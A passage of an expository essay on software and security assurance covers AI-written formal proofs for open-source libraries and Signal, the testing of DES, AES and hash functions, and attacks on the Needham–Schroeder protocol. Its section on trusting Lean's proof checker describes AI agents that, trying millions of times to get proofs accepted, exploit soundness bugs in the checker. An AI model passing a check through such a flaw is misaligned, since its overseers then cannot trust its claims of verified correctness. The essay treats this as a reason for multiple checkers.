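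That tool handles properties simple enough for an automatic solver. For harder theorems, somebody has to find the proof, and large language models have made this less work, which lowers *V* in the inequality above. Models make mistakes, but Kleppmann argued in December 2025 that these hardly matter, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model tries again. Models have also made proof more valuable. They write a great deal of code that nobody wants to review line by line, and they find vulnerabilities quickly, which raises *p* because attackers are more likely to find an error that no ordinary user would trigger.

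In February 2026 Theorem, a company that develops AI for verification, announced that it had translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook on logic and programming from one proof language to another and verified the translation. This took about 2 person-days. The company estimates that doing it by hand would have taken 2.75 person-years, or 350 times as long. A textbook is an easier target than an operating system, but even a tenfold reduction in labor would mean, on the seL4 figures, that removing an error took between one and twelve weeks of work.

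Cryptographic code was an early target, partly because published standards already define exactly what it should compute. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that it was rewriting parts of SymCrypt, the cryptographic library in Windows and its Azure cloud service, in Rust. A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust into Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and engineers then use Lean to prove that the code meets the standard. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) applied the same method to other production code, but left much of the proving to two AI systems, Aristotle and Aleph. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), published the same month, still described verified code as too expensive for most production use.

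### Proofs about 123 libraries

In October 2026 Theorem and the AI company Anthropic published proofs about 123 open-source libraries that OSS-Fuzz was already testing. Anthropic gave its conclusion in the title of *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are small programs that pass a string of bytes to part of a library. A fuzzer runs each test on as many strings as time allows. The researchers automatically turned 239 of these tests into theorems, and Anthropic's model Claude proved them. Each theorem states that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits,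 so testing could not cover them all.

The proofs total about 180 million lines in Rocq, the proof checker formerly called Coq. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

While working on the proofs, Claude found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. This is unusually direct evidence of what proof adds to testing, because both methods started from the same small programs and the fuzzing had begun years earlier. Some of the bugs may rarely cause problems in ordinary use, but an attacker can now use AI to search for those too.

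The theorems apply to a mathematical model of a computer with a RISC-V processor running Linux. They don't cover programs that do several things at once, libraries that a program loads while it is running, or faulty hardware. Most people run these libraries on other processors, usually x86 or ARM, and with a different version of the standard C library. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, explains why moving to x86 is hard. A simple C program on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before it begins its own work as the RISC-V version does. The routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in the x86 version, which programmers have tuned for speed.

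Leip's team nevertheless started in mid-September 2026 and by the end of October had published a proof covering every run of an x86 program from launch to exit. The proof assumes the particular processor in the team's test machine and allows the program to crash during start-up. Those are serious restrictions, but the work took a few weeks, far less than the years people spent on seL4.

### Proofs about Signal

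A program can run without crashing and still give away secrets. In November 2026, Google DeepMind verified that code from libsignal, the software that encrypts Signal messages, met a stricter requirement than not crashing. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An AI agent writes the specification with human guidance, and a team of other agents searches for proofs without human help. The system accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that it establishes the specification people approved.

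The properties concern what an attacker can learn. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a user's keys can't read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again some time after a break-in. Researchers had already proved such properties for protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect such guarantees to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. The proofs extend down to the machine instructions that an ARM processor runs.

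The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, though the company's announcement, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), says only that there were over three million. The result covers a small program that uses libsignal to set up one-to-one conversations and exchange messages (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026). It does not cover the whole library or the Signal app.

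| Project | What the proofs cover | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, 2009 | Full behaviour of 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 |
| OSS-Fuzz libraries, 2026 | No crashes from 239 test programs, on a model of RISC-V and Linux | about 180 million |
| Signal, 2026 | Secrecy and authentication in one-to-one messaging, on a model of ARM | about 6.5 million |

Line counts are a poor guide to how much each project achieved, because people wrote the seL4 proof and AI wrote the other two. The seL4 proof is the shortest in the table, but it is the only one that specifies everything its program does.

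### Trusting the checker

Kleppmann's argument that an invalid proof could hardly get past a proof checker relied on the checker being a small, verified program. Lean's checker, called the kernel, is small, but nobody had finished verifying a Lean kernel. On 1 and 24 August 2026, Lean's developers published reports on *soundness* bugs in the official kernel. These are the worst kind of bug a proof checker can have, because they may let it accept a proof of something false.

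De Moura (2026), the creator of Lean, reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents turned out to be very good at finding such holes. This weakens the argument that a model's mistakes don't matter. A model that makes random mistakes is unlikely to hit on a flaw in the kernel, but one that tries millions of times to get a proof accepted is searching for anything that will get it through, including a soundness bug. Keles (2026) notes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind.

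Lean's developers responded within two months by adding four more kernels, so that users can have every proof checked several times. Claude wrote one of them, called con-leche, under close human supervision, and also proved it consistent. Roughly, the proof shows that everything con-leche accepts is true in a model built from set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The kernel checks Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

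This is somewhat circular, because the official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also contain a bug. The developers therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A false proof would now have to pass both checkers.

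This is a form of N-version programming, but here the versions are less likely to all share the same mistakes. Con-leche and con-ron use the same algorithm, but a proof covers it, and any remaining errors would mostly be in two compilers that have little in common. The official kernel and a third one, lean4lean, are less independent because lean4lean follows the official design very closely. De Moura expects people to finish verifying lean4lean within months.

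Flaws can also lie in the software beneath a proved program, where another kernel won't help. In spring 2026 a researcher fuzzed a version of the compression library zlib written and verified in Lean, as described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me). The verified code produced no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to figures that jmason.ie (2026) reproduced. But the researcher found two bugs outside the proofs, including a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. Earlier studies of verified compilers and distributed systems had found the same pattern.

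### Writing the right specification

Reducing the work of proof doesn't make it easier to decide what to prove. The 123 libraries were a convenient target partly because "it doesn't crash" fits almost any program and takes little thought to specify. But it is a weak specification, since a library for reading photographs would satisfy it even if it returned a black square every time.

For compression, a published standard can serve as a stronger specification, and Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it. The programming language Python has no complete formal definition, only a long manual and a standard implementation called CPython. In a third part of the project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of Python, together with a proof that it matches a formal description of the language. To check whether the description was right, the researchers ran more than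 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed 99.95 per cent of the time, and the remaining cases, which must have numbered in the hundreds, were known oddities (OpenNET).

They had to check the specification by testing, which is probably the best anyone can do when the real standard is the behaviour of an existing program. This is still better than testing the code alone, because a specification is usually much shorter than the proof, and once people are satisfied with it they can change the code and have a machine prove the new version. The trusted specifications and processor model for Signal are about 26,000 lines long, a 250th of the length of the proofs. But they are three times as long as seL4's C code, and a mistake in them could make the theorems meaningless.

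Tolmach and Klaus, who verify software for a living, think the bottleneck has already moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models (*The proof is in the spec*, 2026). They discuss how, in September 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding tool, gave Claude a couple of short prompts asking it to formalise some of the company's code. This led to 16 sets of corrections for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider that a good result, because writing a precise description requires Claude to spell out assumptions that programmers had left vague. But when the same AI model writes both the description and the proof, and nobody checks the description, the process finds bugs without showing that the code is correct.

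Keles also argues that when proofs took years, readers could assume that the theorem behind a "verified" compiler wasn't trivial. A researcher had staked a career on it, referees had read the specification, and other people had built on the result. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of verified software perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those researchers and referees could examine. Specifications apparently need the kind of social scrutiny that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis wrongly thought proofs of programs needed.

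Keles wants people to name the properties they have proved and the assumptions they have made, instead of calling software "formally verified". Databases and other low-level software have properties that engineers can state exactly. For user interfaces, people have only guidelines and tastes, and the same may be true of much of what an AI model does. Where nobody can write down what "correct" means, easier proofs won't help, and engineers still have to rely on the methods that Hoare described in 1996.

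## Testing ciphers by attacking them, from DES to AES

Engineers can now prove that a program computes exactly what a published encryption standard prescribes, but not that the standard itself is hard to break. Assurance for the ciphers people use every day comes almost entirely from testing, in which skilled people spend years trying to break a cipher and publish what they find. If they keep failing, users start to trust it.

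### Why practical ciphers lack proofs

One cipher, the *one-time pad*, does have a complete proof of secrecy, which Claude Shannon published in 1949. The sender combines the message with a random key as long as the message, and never uses that key again. The encrypted text is then equally consistent with every possible message of that length, so no amount of computing helps an attacker. But protecting a gigabyte of records requires first delivering a gigabyte of secret key. When the US government asked for cipher designs in 1974, one of the two acceptable entries used a one-time pad, but "the key management would have been horrendous", as Dickie George of the National Security Agency (NSA) recalled in Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011).

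Practical ciphers reuse a short key, so an attacker can always try every key in turn. A good cipher is usually defined as one that no attack can break faster than this exhaustive search, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a history by the US standards agency. To prove that a cipher meets this definition, mathematicians would have to rule out every possible method of attack, including those nobody has thought of. They haven't managed it for any cipher in wide use. (Some designs come with a proof that breaking them would also solve a famous hard problem, but then everything depends on that problem being hard.)

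### IBM, the NSA and DES

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message authorising a withdrawal, and resend it until the machine was empty. Don Coppersmith, a mathematician on the IBM team, recounts this in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). Meanwhile, the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) was looking for a cipher to protect unclassified government data. It published IBM's design in March 1975 and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

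DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds. Each round mixes half of the block with part of the key, passes the result through eight lookup tables called *S-boxes*, and combines the output with the other half. Everything else in DES only moves bits or adds them together, so without well-chosen S-boxes, an attacker could break the cipher with simple algebra.

The Bureau published the S-boxes, but at the NSA's request IBM did not explain how it had chosen them. Accounts of the NSA's part in the design differ. A staff report by the US Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Unclassified Summary* (1978), found that the agency had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had "indirectly assisted" with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the design. George later said, "We had to change the S-boxes," and that the aim was to make them stronger. Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM team, told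 a workshop that he had changed them himself to meet a security requirement he had not known about (NIST). A declassified NSA history, quoted in an encyclopedia article hosted by SolarSPELL, an educational library, confirms that the agency helped strengthen the S-boxes while pressing for a shorter key.

These accounts disagree about who made the changes, but they are all consistent with the S-boxes ending up stronger. Outsiders could not know that in 1977. They saw unexplained tables in a cipher vetted by an agency whose job included reading other people's messages, and many suspected a hidden "trap door".

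### The dispute over the 56-bit key

A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, possible values. Whitfield Diffie, then at Stanford, read the proposal in 1975 and thought searching them all would be hard but not impossible. In his *Foreword to Cracking DES* (1998), he recalled first estimating that a $650 million machine could do it in a week. When he and his colleague Martin Hellman published their analysis in 1977, they estimated that a $20 million machine could do it in a day.

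In 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on designing a machine that could try every DES key. Bureau officials said their existing computers would need 17,000 years to do this. Most participants thought a special machine would cost $10 million to $12 million, take two to ten years to build, and then need six months to ten years to try every key (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence). According to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Smid, 2021), a second workshop, in 1977, found 56 bits long enough, though it would have preferred 64 and would have rejected 48. Most scientists the Senate staff consulted expected DES to be adequate for at least five to ten years.

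Critics had identified the weakness before the standard took effect, and the Bureau and Tuchman knew of a remedy, which was to encrypt each block three times with different keys and so make the effective key much longer. The two sides disagreed about how fast computers would get cheaper and how long people would go on using DES. The defenders' forecast about computers was reasonable, since nobody publicly recovered a DES key by search for 20 years. But the critics were right that DES would be hard to replace once it was in wide use.

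### How differential cryptanalysis works

The other possibility was a shortcut that avoided trying every key. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published one called *differential cryptanalysis*, in which the attacker follows the difference between two messages as they pass through the cipher.

The difference between two strings of bits is their XOR, written ⊕, which has a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. For example, 0110 ⊕ 1101 = 1011. Ciphers use the same operation to mix in a key.

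Take a toy cipher that encrypts a number from 0 to 15, written as four bits. It XORs the message with a secret key *a*, looks up the result in a table, XORs with a second key *b*, looks up the result in the same table again, and XORs with a third key *c*. The table is one row of a real DES S-box:

| In | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
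| Out | 14 | 4 | 13 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 7 |

The attacker knows the table but not the keys, and can get chosen messages encrypted. The attack has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of messages, *m* and *m*′, whose difference is 1011.
2. Notice that the first key has no effect on the difference, because (*m* ⊕ *a*) ⊕ (*m*′ ⊕ *a*) = *m* ⊕ *m*′. Every pair therefore enters the table with difference 1011, whatever *a* is.
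3. Work out which differences come out of the table. There are only eight pairs to check:

| Pair going in | Pair coming out | Difference coming out |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 11 | 14, 12 | **0010** |
| 1, 10 | 4, 6 | **0010** |
| 2, 9 | 13, 10 | 0111 |
| 3, 8 | 1, 3 | **0010** |
| 4, 15 | 2, 7 | 0101 |
| 5, 14 | 15, 0 | 1111 |
| 6, 13 | 11, 9 | **0010** |
| 7, 12 | 8, 5 | 1101 |

   The difference 0010 comes out half the time. If all 15 possible differences were equally common, it would come out about once in 15.

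4. Guess the last key. Key *b* doesn't change the difference either, so half of the pairs enter the second lookup with difference 0010. For each of the 16 possible values of *c*, the attacker undoes the last XOR, reads the table backwards, and counts the pairs that had this difference. The right value always gives four pairs out of eight. If *b* is 4, for example, no wrong value gives more than two.

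Once *c* is known, the attacker can undo the last lookup and work on finding the other keys. The attack is pointless in a cipher this small, since the attacker has to encrypt all 16 messages anyway. In a full-sized cipher it can save an enormous amount of work, but the attacker needs a likely difference in round after round, and the probabilities of those differences multiply.

Biham and Shamir reported in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* that they could break versions of DES with up to eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than by exhaustive search. Their later paper, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, extended the attack to the full 16 rounds, but the extended attack needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages.

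That number follows from the S-boxes. The attack's best pattern involves three neighbouring S-boxes in every second round. It holds in them with probabilities of 7/32, 4/32 and 5/32, which multiply to about 1 in 234. Biham and Shamir found ways around the first and last few rounds, so the pattern has to hold for only 12, and the S-boxes matter in six of those. The attack therefore takes about 234⁶, or 1.6 × 10¹⁴, tries. The attacker would have to get the victim's machine to encrypt more than a million gigabytes of chosen text under a single key.

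### What the designers had known

DES had resisted the new attack suspiciously well, and in 1994 Coppersmith explained why. The IBM team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, calling it the "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. One rule was that for any input difference, no more than 8 of the 32 possible pairs could produce the same output difference. The team also arranged the S-boxes to make the three-box pattern as unlikely as they could. They kept the rules secret because publishing them would have revealed the technique, which worked against many other ciphers and gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

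The method lag therefore depends on whether it is measured to when IBM's designers knew the method or to when the public did. If wide use began when DES became a standard in 1977, the lag was −3 years for the designers and 13 for the public. If it began in 1981, when the standard for American industry came out, the lags were −7 and 9. The public learned of the method about 16 years after IBM did.

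DES users were protected during those years, but they had little evidence of it. Users of other ciphers were worse off. The Japanese telephone company NTT proposed a cipher called FEAL, and in 1988 Bert den Boer broke its four-round version using an early form of the same idea. If IBM had published its rules, FEAL's designers could have tested their cipher against them.

The designers didn't know about every attack, though. In the early 1990s Mitsuru Matsui developed *linear cryptanalysis*, which looks for sums of input and output bits that agree more often than chance would predict. It needs less text than the differential attack, and the attacker doesn't have to choose that text. Coppersmith acknowledged that a stricter rule for the S-boxes would have given more protection, but as far as he remembered, the team hadn't used it. DES still resisted the attack fairly well, partly because a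 weaker rule happened to help.

### The machine that searched every key

DES fell out of use because its key was short, not because of either shortcut. *Efficient DES Key Search* (Wiener, 1994) described a $1 million machine that would use mature technology to find a key in 3.5 hours on average. Nobody is known to have built it, and US officials kept saying that breaking DES was impractical. In 1997 the company RSA offered a prize for decrypting a DES message, and volunteers with thousands of ordinary computers won it in about five months. Early the next year another group decrypted a second message in 39 days.

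The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, then built a machine to prove the officials wrong. According to Rambus, it took less than a year and cost less than $250,000, most of it for one-time design work. In July 1998 the machine found a key in 56 hours, testing about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it would have covered only a quarter of the possible keys, and the average search would take about four and a half days. In January 1999 the machine and 100,000 networked computers together found another key in 22 hours (Landau).

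Later that year NIST told government agencies to use Triple DES, the three-pass version, in new systems. It withdrew DES altogether in May 2005. People knew of the remedy by 1977, so the adoption lag was 22 to 28 years. For much of that time few attackers could have afforded the search, so this figure overstates the danger. Counted from the publication of Wiener's design, the lag was 5 to 11 years. Much of this delay came from the cost of replacing equipment. NIST reviewed the standard about every five years, and organisations that had already installed DES usually asked to keep it (Smid).

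### Buying attacks before adoption

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a new cipher and had reason to think that people wouldn't trust one from the government. In 1993 the government had announced SKIPJACK, a classified cipher for a chip that would let officials with a court order recover the keys. Five outside experts examined it privately and found no significant risk of a shortcut attack, but few people changed their minds. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T found a flaw in the system for recovering keys. The cipher itself still looked strong for its key length when the government published it in 1998. Like DES, it suggests that secret review can produce a good cipher. But outsiders can't tell a good secret review from a bad one, and NIST's history of DES lists secret ciphers in mobile phones and DVD players that turned out to be weak after millions of people had bought the products.

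In 1997 NIST announced an open competition for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). NIST had no money to pay outside researchers, so it offered the winner only the honour of designing the standard (Smid). The designers, who came from twelve countries, had to publish their ciphers in full, and NIST invited everyone to attack the ciphers. Entrants could improve their own chances by breaking a rival's cipher. The team that broke MAGENTA, for example, included designers of two other entries, Serpent and Twofish.

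NIST accepted 15 ciphers as candidates for AES in August 1998. By the following spring, researchers had reported major attacks on five of them: DEAL, FROG, HPC, LOKI97 and MAGENTA. *Status Report on the First Round* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 1999) describes how NIST confirmed some of these attacks and chose five finalists in which nobody had found a significant weakness. A second round lasted until May 2000. Researchers submitted 65 papers to the two conferences where they discussed the attacks, and all of this happened before anyone depended on the winning cipher.

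The attackers broke none of the finalists, so NIST looked at how close they had come. Cryptographers often attack a version of a cipher with fewer rounds, then try to extend the attack to more rounds. The number of rounds beyond the best attack gives a rough *security margin*. For Rijndael, a Belgian design, the best attacks reached 7 of 10 rounds with the shortest key. For Serpent, which Ross Anderson helped design, they reached 9 of 32. Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues (2001) warn against relying on such numbers in *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)*, because rounds in different ciphers do different amounts of work and a simple design may look weaker just because it attracts more attackers.

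NIST chose Rijndael, which was faster than Serpent, and published it as the AES in 2001. In the terms used for steamboats, NIST judged the cipher safe enough, since it gave up some apparent security margin for speed. In 2011, the best published attack on full AES with its shortest key still needed about a quarter of the work of trying every key, which is far too much to be practical. NIST later used a similar competition to choose standards meant to resist quantum computers.

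Because of the AES competition, AES received a great deal of public testing before deployment, whereas DES received most of its public testing after banks had installed it. The competition did not invent a new method of testing. Differential cryptanalysis had been public for more than a decade by 2001, so the method lag was already negative.

### MD5 and SHA-1 after their first breaks

Finding a weakness doesn't protect anyone until people stop using the weak design. Hash functions show how long that can take. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and a digital signature usually covers the fingerprint instead of the file. Two different files with the same fingerprint are called a *collision*. If an attacker can make a harmless file and a harmful file that collide, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

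Ronald Rivest published the hash function MD5 in 1992. Four years later Hans Dobbertin found a collision in its central component and advised people to switch to another hash function. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues produced collisions in the whole function. Even that did not persuade everyone, so in 2008 another group used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate that would have let them impersonate almost any secure website. In 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spyware that used an MD5 collision to forge a Microsoft signature and pass itself off as a Windows update.

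SHA-1, a US government standard from 1995, lasted longer. In 2005 Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu described a way to find collisions about 2,000 times faster than by brute force, though it still required too much computation to try. Researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced the first collision in 2017, using the equivalent of 6,500 years on one ordinary processor and 110 years on one graphics processor.

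| | MD5 | SHA-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 1992 | 1995 |
| Theoretical break | 1996 | 2005 |
| First collision | 2004 | 2017 |
| Known misuse | Flame, discovered 2012 | none publicly known |
| Withdrawal | 2011, internet standards body rules it out for signatures | end of 2030, under NIST's 2022 plan |
| Years from theoretical break to withdrawal | 15 | 25 |

Official withdrawal dates don't always match when an algorithm goes out of use. Web browsers stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates around the time of the first collision, so its most exposed use ended long before its official withdrawal date of 2030. MD5 remained in use after its official withdrawal, and in 2024 researchers exploited it to break RADIUS, a protocol that many networks still use to check who is logging in.

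NIST had published SHA-256, a stronger hash function, by 2002, three years before the theoretical break of SHA-1. Adoption was slow partly because two computers can use a new hash function only if both support it, so whoever switches first gets little benefit and may lose contact with older equipment. The early breaks also did no direct harm, but they were useful warnings. The one for MD5 came eight years before the first MD5 collision, and the one for SHA-1 came twelve years before the first SHA-1 collision. Browser makers acted on the SHA-1 warning and had mostly finished replacing it in time. Microsoft still had a system that signed certificates with MD5 when attackers used it for the Flame malware, more than a decade after Dobbertin's advice.

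## Checking security protocols, from Needham–Schroeder to TLS 1.3

A strong cipher doesn't protect someone who shares the key with the wrong person. Before two computers can talk privately, they have to establish each other's identity and agree on a key. They do this by exchanging a few messages under fixed rules, called a *security protocol*. An attacker who controls the network can delay these messages, replay them, or feed part of one conversation into another. Some of these attacks defeat the protocol without breaking the cipher, and experts have missed them even in a protocol with only three messages.

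### The Needham–Schroeder protocol

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published several protocols, one of which used public-key encryption. In this kind of encryption, anyone can use Alice's public key to encrypt a message to her, but only Alice has the secret key that decrypts it. The full protocol has seven messages, four of which just fetch public keys from a server. The other three are supposed to convince Alice and Bob that they are talking to each other:

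| Message | From | To | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Bob | *a*, "Alice" | Bob |
| 2 | Bob | Alice | *a*, *b* | Alice |
| 3 | Alice | Bob | *b* | Bob |

Here *a* and *b* are *nonces*, random numbers that Alice and Bob make up for this conversation only. Only Bob can decrypt message 1, so when *a* comes back, Alice concludes that Bob is there. Bob concludes the same about Alice when *b* comes back, because only she can decrypt message 2. They can then include the two secret numbers in later messages to prove who they are.

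### Lowe's attack

In 1995 Gavin Lowe of Oxford University published a way to defeat the protocol. Suppose Alice starts a conversation with Charlie, who is a legitimate user of the network but dishonest. Charlie can use her messages to pose as Alice to Bob:

| Step | What happens | Contents | Encrypted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice writes to Charlie | *a*, "Alice" | Charlie |
| 2 | Charlie, posing as Alice, writes to Bob | *a*, "Alice" | Bob |
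| 3 | Bob replies to "Alice", and Charlie intercepts it | *a*, *b* | Alice |
| 4 | Charlie passes Bob's reply to Alice as his own | *a*, *b* | Alice |
| 5 | Alice answers Charlie | *b* | Charlie |
| 6 | Charlie, posing as Alice, answers Bob | *b* | Bob |

Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he gets Alice to decrypt it. She suspects nothing because she is expecting a message of this form from Charlie. Bob then believes he is talking to Alice, who has never contacted him. If Bob is a bank that accepts the two nonces as proof of identity, Charlie can tell it to empty Alice's account.

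The repair is to add Bob's name to the contents of message 2. In step 4 Alice would then find Bob's name in a message that was supposed to come from Charlie, and she would stop.

The protocol had been in print for 17 years before anyone broke it. The following year, Lowe showed in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* that a computer could find the attack. FDR is a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events a system allows. Lowe gave it descriptions of Alice, Bob and an intruder who could intercept any message, decrypt those meant for him, replay those he couldn't read, and build new ones from the numbers he had learned. Most checks took less than two minutes. FDR found no attack on the repaired protocol when Alice and Bob each took part in only one run, and Lowe then proved by hand that any attack on a larger system would also work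 on this small one.

Meadows, in *Analyzing the Needham-Schroeder Public Key Protocol*, describes tools that analysed protocols before FDR did, most of them built specially for the job. Lowe had shown that a general-purpose checker like FDR could do it too.

### Why a 1989 logic approved the protocol

Needham himself had helped to analyse the protocol six years before Lowe's attack. In *A Logic of Authentication*, Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989) set out rules for what each participant may believe after each message. Under one rule, roughly, if Alice believes only she and Bob know a secret, she may conclude that any encrypted message containing it, other than her own, came from Bob. They found that an intruder could exploit the four messages that fetch public keys by replaying old ones. But they concluded that the other three messages worked, leaving Alice and Bob each with a secret that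 the other would accept as known only to the two of them.

In Lowe's attack, Charlie also knows the secrets. Lowe called the 1989 result an incorrect proof, which is a little harsh. Burrows and colleagues had written that they allowed for hostile intruders but did not try to deal with an untrustworthy participant. Their conclusion holds if everyone Alice chooses to talk to is honest.

An evaluation's **threat model** is the list of attacks it is meant to cover. For protocols, it specifies what the attacker can do. In 1983, Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao proposed the model that became standard. As *The Logic of Authentication Protocols* explains, every message passes through their attacker, who can read, alter and redirect it, but can decrypt it only with the right key. So a threat model that could cover Charlie existed before the 1989 logic, and Burrows and colleagues cited it. They chose a simpler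 one because they thought protocol designers most needed help with the beliefs of honest participants.

The logic was useful within its limits. Burrows and colleagues used it to find weaknesses in four of the eight protocols they studied, including a draft of X.509, an international standard. They described how an intruder could get Alice to start a conversation with him and use her answer to deceive Bob, and they suggested adding Bob's name to the last message. The attack and the repair are very close to Lowe's. They came across the attack while checking whether old messages could pass as new, and seem not to have tried it on Needham's own protocol.

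### Proof by reduction

Lowe's analysis assumes that encryption is perfect, so nobody can read a message without the key. The usual reason, given in Paulson's *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I* (2022), is that no protocol could be secure otherwise. But trusting the encryption still requires evidence. For ciphers such as AES, the evidence is that many skilled people have tried to break them and failed. In the early 1980s Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali found another kind of evidence for public-key encryption. In a *proof by reduction*, the designer shows that anyone who could break the scheme could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is hard.

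Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. In a toy version, the receiver picks two primes, 3 and 7, and keeps them secret. The public key consists of their product, 21, and the number 5.

- To encrypt 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21 and takes the remainder after dividing by 21. The result is always 1, 4 or 16.
- To encrypt 1, the sender does the same, multiplies by 5 and takes the remainder again. The result is always 5, 17 or 20.
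- To decrypt, the receiver divides by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit was 0, and a remainder of 2 means it was 1.

With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to tell the two groups of numbers apart without knowing the primes. The proof shows that reading the messages is just as hard. Suppose somebody has a program that guesses encrypted bits correctly 51 per cent of the time. Anyone who wants to know which group a number belongs to can use it like this:

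1. Multiply the number by a random square, which gives a random member of the same group.
2. Ask the program to guess the bit.
3. Repeat about 20,000 times with new random squares, and count how often the program guesses 1.
4. Compare the count with the program's results on bits whose values are already known.

The counts will almost certainly show which group the number is in. So any fast program with even a slight advantage in guessing the message could be used to solve the hard problem, and if the problem really is hard, no such program exists.

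The theorem also has a threat model, in which the attacker knows the public key and sees encrypted messages but gets no help from the receiver. If the receiver does help, the scheme is easy to break. An attacker who intercepts the number 17 can multiply it by 4, a square, to get 68, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. The receiver has never seen 5 before and may agree to decrypt it. The result is 1, which tells the attacker that 17 also decrypts to 1.

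By the early 1990s theorists had defined stronger threat models, in which the attacker can get other messages decrypted, and had found encryption schemes they could prove secure in those models. Later researchers combined this work with the study of protocols. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) proved that Lowe's repaired protocol resists active attacks if its encryption is proven secure in a suitable model of this kind.

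### Cash machines

Banks protected their cash machines with DES, a cipher that could be broken only by an expensive search for the key. Customers still complained of withdrawals they hadn't made. In 1992 hundreds of them sued British banks, and Ross Anderson, their expert witness, interviewed former bank employees and criminals to find out what had gone wrong. In his 1993 paper *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, he reported that designers had used the wrong threat model. They had prepared for skilled attackers who would break the encryption, but most fraud came from mistakes in installing and running the systems.

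Some banks printed full account numbers on receipts, so a thief could watch a customer type a PIN, pick up the discarded receipt and make a working card. Some stored the encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number, so a thief could put someone else's account number on his own card and use his own PIN. One bank borrowed a contractor's laptop to create a key it would share with Visa. The laptop recorded everything that passed through it, and the contractor, who said he did it for fun, used the recording to decrypt the key from which the bank calculated all its customers' PINs.

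Anderson thought designers had the wrong threat model because nobody told them how their systems failed. After an air crash, investigators publish their findings and pilots study them, but when customers complained to British banks, the banks told them they were mistaken or lying. A minister said in 1992 that errors affected at most two of the three million cash-machine transactions made each day. During the lawsuit the figure rose in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, about a quarter of people who use a machine once a week for 50 years would experience at least one error. American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating, which gave them more reason to find the faults.

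His sample came from litigation and from criminals willing to talk, so it can't show exactly how common each fraud was. It does show that attackers had much easier options than breaking DES. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) uses the study to criticise how developers test AI.

### Timing attacks

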